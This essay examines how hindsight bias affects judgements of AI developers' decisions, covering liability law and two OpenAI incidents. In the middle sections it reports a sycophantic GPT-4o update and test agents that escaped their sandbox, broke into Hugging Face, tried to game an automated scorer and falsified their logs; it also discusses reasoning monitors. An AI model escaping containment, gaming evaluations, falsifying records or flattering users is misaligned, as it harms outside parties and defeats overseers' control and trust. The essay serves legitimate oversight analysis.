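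The dissenters' point applies whenever people dispute what the decision-maker saw or did. Hiding an attack from reviewers does little harm if everyone accepts the developer's test logs, but if the logs are missing, reviewers who don't know about the attack may believe the staff too easily.

In a split trial, jurors decide on fault before they hear how badly anyone was hurt. This guards mainly against the effect of severity that Caplan and colleagues found among anaesthetists. Peters cites a mock-trial experiment by Horowitz and Bordens in which plaintiffs won less often when the trial was split, but received more money when they won, possibly because jurors in an ordinary trial sometimes resolve their doubts about fault by awarding less. If so, splitting trials could leave a developer's average payment unchanged while making the payment in each case less predictable.

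Peters would still test split trials before adopting any reform that clearly favours defendants. His list of even-handed reforms also includes requiring unanimous verdicts, letting jurors take notes and ask questions, and explaining hindsight bias to them. The evidence on warnings gives little reason to expect that explaining the bias would help much.

### Deferring to the decision-maker

The business judgment rule protects company directors when shareholders sue over a decision that lost money. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders overcome that presumption, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise. According to Rachlinski, the rule exists partly because judges doubt they can tell bad management from bad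 luck in hindsight, so they don't hold directors liable for ordinary negligence in business decisions.

Citigroup's directors won such a case in 2009. Shareholders blamed them for the bank's huge losses on risky mortgages and listed public warning signs that the board had supposedly ignored. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed those claims, reasoning that a court can hardly ever determine in hindsight whether directors evaluated a business risk properly. It let only a separate claim about the departing chief executive's pay continue.

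In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in how they had informed themselves before approving the company's sale. They had approved it in a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the merger agreement or asking for a study of what the company was worth. The result looked good, because the buyer was offering $55 a share when the market price was about $38. A court that examines the process can therefore fault a badly made decision that a reviewer of results would have passed. An AI company's board that approved a release without reading the risk report would be open to the same criticism.

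A court can defer to a board's decision only if the board made one. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

Deference also protects many careless decisions, because gross negligence is much harder to prove than negligence. Delaware extended this protection in 1986 by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The rule is a poor model for judging harm to outsiders. Shareholders profit when a risk succeeds and can spread their money over many companies, but the hospitals in the earlier example had no share in the developer's profits. Peters reports that the psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar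 good-faith standard for negligence cases, but recommended split trials instead.

### When judges cite hindsight to dismiss a case

American judges also invoke hindsight in securities fraud cases, where investors typically claim that managers hid bad news. The phrase "fraud by hindsight" comes from a 1978 opinion by Judge Henry Friendly. He rejected a complaint that used a bank's later disclosures to argue that its earlier reports had been fraudulent. In the meantime, oil prices had soared and New York City had fallen into financial crisis, and the bank could not have foreseen either any better than anyone else. In 1990, Judge Frank Easterbrook made this a general principle, writing that there is no "fraud by hindsight". Judges had been using the phrase in published opinions about twice a year. They then used it nearly 27 times a year, while the number of such lawsuits only roughly tripled.

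*Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) investigated whether judges used the doctrine to correct a bias or to dispose of cases. It examined 1,097 published opinions in securities class actions from 1991 to 2002, of which 320 used the phrase "fraud by hindsight". Defendants won in 70% of the opinions that used it and 47% of those that didn't. This gap doesn't prove that the doctrine decided the cases, because judges may have added the phrase after making up their minds.

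The way judges used the doctrine is better evidence of its purpose:

- **Timing.** More than 90% of the uses came when judges were ruling on the complaint, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. That is when a bad outcome is most informative, because the judge hasn't yet seen what the managers knew. Hindsight bias is a greater danger later.
- **Issue.** In over 98% of the uses, judges were discussing whether managers had intended to deceive. The researchers expected hindsight to do more damage to a different judgement, whether uncertain information had been important enough to disclose.
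- **Direction.** Judges readily dismissed cases because a company had printed a warning in its documents, although a warning seems more prominent once the event has happened. They guarded against hindsight when it helped investors and ignored it when it helped companies.
- **Reasoning.** In a sample of 125 opinions, only four rejected the outcome as a basis for the claim because such evidence was unreliable.

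Gulati and colleagues concluded that courts used the doctrine mainly to screen cases early, and that it did little to correct hindsight bias. All three researchers had previously linked the doctrine to that bias, so their earlier work favoured a different result. They took no position on whether early screening was a good idea. Their data cover only published opinions, but they doubt that many important rulings went unpublished.

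One of their cases shows the drawback of barring claims of fraud by hindsight. Hanover Direct, a direct-mail company, sold securities when 95% of a financial quarter had passed. Soon afterwards, it announced that the response to its mailings that quarter had been lower than usual. Investors asked the court to infer that the managers had known this at the time of the sale. The court noted that investors could not plead fraud by hindsight and refused, although the short time between the sale and the announcement made the inference strong.

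AI cases could go the same way. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to closely screen many negligence claims against AI developers and dismiss them early, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep useful abilities off the market. A judge who does this by citing hindsight may throw out a claim when the harm is the best evidence available. Reviewers outside court should also be wary when a developer dismisses a criticism as hindsight. The developer ought to be able to identify what the critic knows that its own staff could not have known.

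### Measuring conduct against a standard set in advance

Rachlinski's other kind of adaptation gives the court a fixed standard for judging the defendant's conduct. Courts treat following an industry's custom or a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care. In medicine, as he describes the rule, custom is decisive, so a doctor who treated a patient as other doctors would have is not liable. Jurors then have to establish what doctors normally did, and knowing that the patient died has little bearing on that.

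Under patent law, an inventor can't patent something obvious, but most inventions look obvious once someone has made them. Courts therefore consider evidence such as whether others had long tried and failed to meet the need that the invention met. A reviewer deciding whether a weakness in a model was obvious could similarly check how many competent testers had looked for weaknesses of that kind, and for how long, without finding it.

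Custom is a weaker guide for AI than for medicine, because a handful of competing companies set it and have an interest in keeping it undemanding. The tugboat case shows that American courts can reject a custom that falls short of reasonable care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the same case to argue that voluntary standards could already have legal force. A court could use the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to judge what reasonable practice was, even though no law requires developers to follow it.

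A safe harbour goes further than custom because it guarantees in advance that anyone who meets a stated rule will not be liable. Trustees once had this protection in England, where from the 18th century the courts kept a short list of approved investments, at first only government bonds. A trustee who bought from the list could not be held liable in hindsight, but one who bought anything else was judged by the result and had to make good any loss. Trustees responded by sticking to a narrow set of low-risk, low-yield investments.

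A safe harbour for AI could also lead developers to focus on the listed tests. In the earlier example, a $1 million test was worth $8 million because it might reveal a hidden weakness in the model. If the safe harbour's rules were written before that kind of weakness was discovered and don't mention the test, the developer can skip it without legal risk. Updating the rules often would reduce this problem. So would a narrower safe harbour, such as one that protects developers only from claims that they should have run more tests of the listed kinds.

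### Dropping the question of fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Peters notes that Korobkin and Ulen proposed wider use of it as a remedy for hindsight bias. If a court doesn't have to decide whether a developer should have foreseen an attack, hindsight bias can distort the verdict less. Foreseeability still plays some role, because American courts reserve strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and the danger has to be foreseeable. But courts assess the activity in general rather than a particular decision by one company.

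The drawback appears when a developer's caution costs other people more than it costs the developer. In the earlier example, delaying a release would cost $20 million and remove a 1% risk of a $1 billion loss, an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose only $5 million of the cost falls on the developer, and the other $15 million falls on users who have to wait. The developer compares only its own costs:

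| Legal rule | Developer's expected cost if it releases now | Developer's cost if it delays | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judged by what was known at the time | $0 | $5 million | Release |
| Negligence, if hindsight leads courts to find fault after every harm | $10 million | $5 million | Delay |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | Delay |

The delay still costs society more than it saves, but the developer has a reason to choose it under strict liability, or under a negligence rule that hindsight has turned into strict liability in practice. If the developer bore the whole $20 million, it would release under all three rules.

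This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The benefits of these models go mostly to people other than the developer. A developer that had to pay for every plausible but mistaken diagnosis might stop its model from discussing symptoms, even if the model's answers did far more good than harm. Some defenders of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block any particular risky answer, and that a subsidy precise enough to remove that reason would be very hard to run.

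Calling an AI model a product would not necessarily avoid the question of fault either. As Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional explains, the American Law Institute's influential 1998 guidance on product liability treats design flaws much as negligence law does, by comparing risks with benefits. Most complaints about a model's safeguards would be about its design.

Under strict liability, careful and careless developers both pay, so a payment is not evidence of whether the decision was sound. Strict liability can still be the fairest way to decide who bears a loss.

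### Proposals for AI developers

Few of these rules exist for AI in the United States. Ramakrishnan's survey, which runs to mid-2026, found that ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. California has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The state also lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue developers under product liability principles.

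The European Union has moved further towards liability without fault. It abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, but had already adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and under it injured people don't have to prove negligence. By default, a developer can escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts will therefore still have to work out what experts could have known, which risks hindsight bias.

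Several American proposals would give developers a safe harbour. In 2025, Ball offered two versions. In the first, developers would accept a central regulator, either a government agency or a private body like the one overseeing securities brokers, in exchange for full protection from liability or firm limits on it. In the second, developers would qualify by meeting the industry's best practices, and a company could choose not to follow them and risk liability in court. Ball acknowledges that political pressure could distort the first version and that courts could gradually erode the second.

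The original version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Hindsight can't bias a decision to certify a model before any harm has occurred. But the certificate's value depends on how independent the certifier is, and a body that competes for developers' fees has a reason to be lenient.

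Kierans and colleagues propose voluntary federal certification modelled on nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the amount of insurance available to it, which helps victims receive money quickly. A similar cap could reward AI developers for documenting their safety work thoroughly. But a cap doesn't limit the damage, so a developer that could cause $10 billion in harm under a $1 billion cap has a financial reason to count only a tenth of it.

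For catastrophic harm, the legal scholars Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil have argued for strict liability. A narrow version would apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept it, because they have generally refused to apply strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. It is also hard to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may qualify, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability too. Ball doubts that liability of any kind does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs.

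Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove in some cases. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone, as it can when surgeons leave a sponge inside a patient. This is the opposite of withholding the outcome. Under the milder version of the proposal, the developer could try to rebut the inference with its test records.

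## Two OpenAI incidents and how the decisions behind them were reviewed

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two episodes in which its decisions ended badly, so outsiders can try to judge those decisions by what was known at the time. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Between May and July 2026, its staff repeatedly let training and testing continue after signs of trouble, and AI agents in one of the tests then broke into Hugging Face.

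### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy in an AI model, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains the term, is the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement. The updated GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, acknowledges that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including for mental health. It also describes the evidence that the company had before the launch:

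| Evidence before the launch | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Hardly, because none of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | No reported failure | Hardly, because they looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Hardly, because people may also like being flattered |
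| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | Possibly, though nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to withhold the update. It launched the update because users in the trial had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

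In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison had criticised that post as "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025), he welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The longer account is more useful to a reviewer because it includes evidence against the launch. But OpenAI wrote it after the withdrawal and didn't publish the testers' notes, so their wording may have been milder or stronger than "slightly off".

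#### Was the release a mistake on the day?

OpenAI now thinks it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Whether that was clear at the time depends on how often testers complain about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the others. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 17%. A 17% chance wouldn't justify abandoning an update, but it could easily justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering the testers.

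The weaker part of OpenAI's reasoning was giving the user trial more weight than the testers' judgment. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on those ratings made the model please users in ways that were bad for them, a trial that measured whether users were pleased would still go well. So the good result couldn't show whether the model was better or only more flattering, and OpenAI could have recognized this before the launch.

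It is also fair to criticize OpenAI for not testing for sycophancy, because the company had reasons before the launch to choose that test over the many others it could have run. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. A reviewer would have found the same gap even if users had never complained.

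Other criticisms are weaker. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. It would be unfair to expect staff to have predicted this, although a test of the finished model wouldn't have required that prediction. Staff could also undo the update in a day, and a reversible decision needs less caution. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief mistake reached many of them, and a slower rollout would have reduced that number.

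OpenAI promised to treat model behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These are sensible lessons, but they don't prove the company was at fault, because it learned them only after seeing the failure.

#### The lawsuits over the original launch

Courts face a similar question about OpenAI's first release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, about two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before Google. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. No court had ruled on the merits of these claims by the end of 2025.

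A court can establish how long the testing lasted without considering the death. To find the release careless, it would also need evidence of what longer testing was likely to reveal. OpenAI made one relevant remark in its account of the 2025 update, that people had used ChatGPT less for deeply personal advice a year earlier. It wrote this before the Raines sued, so it wasn't preparing a defence against them, but usage records from 2024 would be better evidence of what the company could have foreseen.

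### Hugging Face: decisions to continue

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed test environment for safety. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task with software tools, was meant to work alone and without internet access.

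Agents left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

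OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that allows outsiders to reconstruct the main decisions:

| Date | What staff had found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
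| 5–6 July | After the server failed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible.

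#### Late May

OpenAI hasn't identified the team that noticed the message board, or said how much it saw and whom it told. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the team "decided not to interfere", not to halt work and not to report the matter upwards. The technical report confirms only that the team observed the activity. The team may have considered those options and rejected them, or it may never have thought it had a decision to make.

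The sighting concerned training runs in which agents had been trying to get files they needed for their tasks. The earliest message on the board, from 12 May, was a request for a missing file, which looks more like an oddity than the start of an attack. Forbidden internet access was more serious because it meant the barrier around the agents had failed.

Pausing the runs would have delayed research on models that the company didn't plan to sell, and telling the security team would have taken almost no effort.

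#### 27 June

A month later, responders had learned that agents in a hacking test, with safeguards switched off, were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. They don't seem to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before. Responders found evidence of that only on 5 July, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the on-call staff knew it when they gave their advice.

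OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. A hacking test naturally sets off security alerts, so staff may have thought the agents were just doing their task. It may also have been hard to stop the test quickly. OpenAI has since begun to build tools for halting tests across the company and to specify who has the authority to halt them. If on-call staff lacked both the tools and the authority, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set up the tests without them.

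#### 5 to 7 July

By 5 July, the problem was clearly more than a harmless side effect. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. They also reported the main flaw to the company that makes the server software.

However, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had described the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. The rebuild wiped the board, but staff had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages were still available.

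Staff could instead have kept the tests off until someone had worked out what the agents had been doing. They could also have resumed other tests and left out the research model, or run it only with a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

#### What stopping would have cost

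OpenAI does not estimate the cost of stopping at any of these points, but it writes that its later pause in training involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research". The pause covered OpenAI's newest models and came with a large security overhaul, so halting one test in June would have cost far less.

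We can still work out what someone would have had to believe to keep going. Suppose a halt of several days cost $1 million, and a break-in at another company would do $50 million of damage. The halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 2 percentage points. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how staff could have had good reason to stop even if they thought an attack unlikely, as long as they thought a short investigation might make one somewhat less likely.

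### How the reviews compare

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Only "should have" admits a failure, since "could have" means just that an earlier response was possible. The mention of hindsight makes both wordings less clear, because if staff should have responded at the time, they didn't need hindsight to know it. Neither version identifies the signals, so readers can't tell which decisions OpenAI regrets.

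News reports emphasised the warnings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, found the calendar the most interesting part of the account. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different faults. Staff noticed the alert of 27 June, investigated it, found the message board and judged that the test could go on.

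Hindsight may also have made one of OpenAI's remedies look better than it is. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI explains in the same post that its investigators had used lessons from the incident to improve a monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate doesn't show how well a monitor would have worked in June, and a fair test would use the version that existed then.

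#### The outside investigation

For the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could examine the period from 26 June, which included the on-call staff's advice, but almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. They weren't asked to examine whether OpenAI's staff decided well, so their findings can't settle that question.

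OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

To their credit, they also disclosed a pressure towards leniency. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been more critical without that pressure.

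In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI with inviting independent researchers but objected that the company chose them and decided what they saw. Three investigators had to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators never had access to the research model behind most of the attack.

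OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. Greenblatt said that the team's understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" during the final visit, when it received much fuller data. If the review had ended on schedule, the team might have produced a convincing but mistaken account.

Mowshowitz's objection that OpenAI's technical report includes none of its employees' reasoning matters more for judging the decisions. The report shows that on-call staff advised against stopping the test, but not what they thought might happen, whether anyone disagreed or who accepted the advice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help a reviewer judge how clearly staff had told the agents what was off limits.

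Both reviews therefore contain much more information about the AI systems than about the managers. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR at least examined the company's own reasoning about risk. The public inquiries into the OpenAI incident have a better chance of obtaining the staff's messages.

#### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later listed five things she had been wrong about when she started. She had expected a few agents, not about 1,200. She had thought talk of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled description of something ordinary. She had assumed they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to put so much effort into falsifying the logs of their actions.

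The list is good evidence that the scale and manner of the attack were hard to foresee. Cotra studies AI risk for a living and already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but still underestimated what they had done. Her admission is also more credible than a claim to have known all along, because people usually misremember having foreseen more than they did. She may have overstated the contrast between what she expected and what happened, though, since she wanted readers to take the incident as a serious warning.

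The list can't show what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen. Cotra knew the outcome, but she lacked information that people inside the company had. Some of them had seen a message board in May, and others had found one in June. A careful decision also didn't depend on the details that surprised her. Someone who knew that agents trained for hacking had got onto the internet could have worried about a break-in somewhere without imagining 700 agents working together.

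### What came out later

Two reports in September added to the record of events at the time of the decisions. On 16 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May, nearly two months before the breach, according to researchers who had reviewed the activity (CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI had already disclosed that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. It described this as part of unrelated research and found no evidence of a link to the July attack.

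The May activity makes it easier to argue that an attack on an outside company was foreseeable, but only to someone who knew about the May activity. The team that saw forbidden internet access that month may not have known which sites the agents had visited. If its members could have found out by opening a log, the company had a reason to look and could have done so easily.

The other report is more damaging. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of 29 September about two employees who had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

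Marcus concludes that OpenAI should replace its management. The emails are strong evidence because they predate the harm, but they became public only after a famous break-in. As with the 400 warnings in the earlier example, a reviewer would need to compare them with the other emails executives received and read the rest of the correspondence.

This warning is harder to dismiss than a prediction of a particular attack, which executives might reasonably have thought far-fetched. It identified a missing safeguard, and they could have checked that by asking for a list of tests that ran without monitoring. The reply that the newspaper describes also covers only the burden of a precaution, which is one side of the Hand formula.

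### Which criticisms survive an ex ante test

OpenAI had tested the sealed environment, so at first it could reasonably run the tests without reasoning monitors and rely on the seal instead. It could no longer reasonably do so once a team had seen agents reach the internet. The decision is even harder to defend if executives had already heard the employees' concern and responded only by citing the release schedule.

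The clearest failure in late May was that news of the sighting didn't reach the leaders who would later need it. OpenAI itself blames weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone predicting an attack, because the sighting would have been worth reporting even if the board had turned out harmless. But it applies more to the company than to the team, whose members may have told someone. Whether the team should have stopped the training depends on how much forbidden access it saw, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

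The advice of 27 June is the hardest of the decisions to defend on what staff knew at the time. The responders' findings meant that the test environment was no longer keeping agents apart or confining them to their tasks. The responders could have had a good reason to continue, such as a plan to watch the agents closely and learn how they were getting around these limits. Without a recorded reason, it would have been sensible to pause the test, or at least to make sure that a senior person understood the finding and agreed to continue. A reviewer who read the same file on 10 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, could have made this criticism.

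Stopping that test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that got out in July used a different weakness, which nobody at OpenAI had yet found. This would matter to a court deciding whether the advice caused the damage, but it doesn't make the advice any better. It would be unfair, though, to blame the on-call staff for failing to imagine an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, when it surprised even Cotra afterwards.

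Critics have been harshest about the decision to resume. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz calls letting the models continue after the rebuild an "utterly insane move". Knowing that the repairs failed within about a day probably contributed to that judgment. Engineers normally handle a broken server by finding the fault, fixing it and restarting. OpenAI's staff did more than restart the server, and missing a flaw that the software's own maker didn't know about isn't careless in itself.

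But the usual approach assumes that whatever caused the fault won't look for another one. Here, agents had caused it by finding an unknown flaw in the server, and OpenAI was about to give the same kind of agents a similar task on a rebuilt version of that server. Closing the known gaps was therefore weak evidence that the agents would stay inside, and staff could have recognised this on 6 July. Resuming the next day, without reasoning monitors and before anyone in charge understood the message board, would have been unsound even if the new repairs had held.

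It is less clear how much the leaders who allowed it are personally to blame. They didn't know about the board, and the episode may have looked to them like a conventional security problem with a conventional solution. If responders reported it clearly in June and a manager ignored them, that manager is mainly at fault. If the company had no route for such a report, the fault lies with the executives who ran hacking tests on their most persistent models without creating one.

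## A review procedure that guards against both unfair blame and leniency

Nearly everyone who has publicly judged OpenAI's decisions already knew how they turned out, and nobody has published the staff's own reasons for making them. A planned review could deal with both problems. The eight steps in this table combine measures that researchers have mostly studied one at a time. Nobody appears to have tried them together on a real decision by an AI developer.

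| Step | Error it guards against | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the decision-time record | Blame for ignoring warnings that nobody gave, and leniency when real warnings disappear | Researchers have proposed it for AI, but its effect on bias is unknown |
| 2. Establish who knew what, and when | Blaming people for facts that never reached them, and excusing a company that had those facts | Courts do this routinely, but its effect on bias is unknown |
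| 3. Give the record to a panel that doesn't know the outcome | Blame for bad luck and credit for good luck | Withholding outcomes works in experiments. No field trial seems to exist, and mixing in other cases is only a proposal |
| 4. Ask a second panel that knows the outcome, and compare | Bias that reviewers don't notice in themselves | Experimenters measure bias this way, but not as part of a review |
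| 5. List the alternatives and their costs | Blame that ignores the cost of caution, and leniency that ignores cheap precautions | One experiment supports a version of it |
| 6. State how much weight the outcome gets | Counting the outcome twice, or ignoring it when it is evidence | Only a proposal |
| 7. Rate the process and the decision separately | Letting a defensible choice excuse poor preparation, or the reverse | Only a proposal |
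| 8. Review a random sample of uneventful decisions | Leniency towards careless decisions that caused no harm | Studying near misses has improved safety elsewhere, but random review of AI decisions is only a proposal |

The hospital case, which is invented, shows how the steps work. Before the attack, the developer estimated that release would bring $150 million in benefits and carry a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage.

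### Securing the record

As soon as the developer learns of the attack, someone outside the team that approved the release copies the test results, risk estimates, messages and approval forms, along with their editing histories. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what investigators need on the technical side: logs of an AI agent's actions and written reasoning, documents about the system, access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack such material, because developers contribute voluntarily and much of it is sensitive.

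AI agents can also tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Developers therefore need to keep logs where agents can't alter them. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* recommends treating tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

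The investigators then write a dated list of who received each piece of information and what they could have done about it. Suppose the developer's staff had 31 unresolved concerns shortly before the release and time to check ten of them. One of the 31 was an engineer's note that the team had tested a repaired safeguard only in English. The engineer's team leader read the note, but no executive did. The attackers later got past that safeguard by writing in Portuguese. The reviewers' file must contain all 31 concerns, not just those that seem relevant after the attack.

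### Two panels

The organiser recruits 24 people with suitable experience and randomly assigns half to each panel, so any difference between the panels' judgements is unlikely to come from who is on them. Every reviewer reads the same six files, with names and dates changed. One describes the hospital release, and the other five describe decisions that ended well. The blind panel learns none of the outcomes, and the informed panel learns all of them.

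Each reviewer privately estimates the chance of serious damage within a year, chooses among the options the developer had, and ranks the unresolved concerns by how urgently they needed checking. The answers should be private because one member who recognised the case could tell the rest. Discussion is also unlikely to help, since Gordon lists it among measures that have failed to reduce hindsight bias.

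Gordon proposed mixing cases in this way for expert witnesses, and compared it to a police line-up. An expert who receives a single file can guess that the decision ended badly, because someone has opened a case about it. An expert who receives several files may still look for a bad decision, but is less likely to fault a sound one just because it is the one on trial. Gordon wanted the other files to describe sound decisions that involved a real dilemma, and suggested that courts could prepare a pool of them once and reuse it.

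An AI review could also include a file with a known serious flaw, since a panel that overlooks the flaw is too lenient to trust. In this example, the flaw is that one of the five other developers skipped a test that its own rules required.

The panels give these answers about the hospital release:

| | Blind panel | Informed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of serious damage | 3% | 9% |
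| Would have released the model to everyone | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Would have released it to vetted defenders first | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Would have withheld it | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Rank of the English-only note among the 31 concerns | 7th | 1st |

The informed panel's average estimate is six percentage points higher. If the estimates within each panel have a standard deviation of five points, the true effect of knowing the outcome could be from about 2 to 10 points, which is too imprecise to use as a correction. The gap is more useful as a warning to the report's writers, who also know about the attack and may feel that the risk was obvious. They should base any finding of fault on the blind panel's answers.

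The ranking of the English-only note shows that a criticism can survive this test. The note ranked first with knowledge of the attack and seventh without it, but staff had time to check the top ten, so the company should have checked it.

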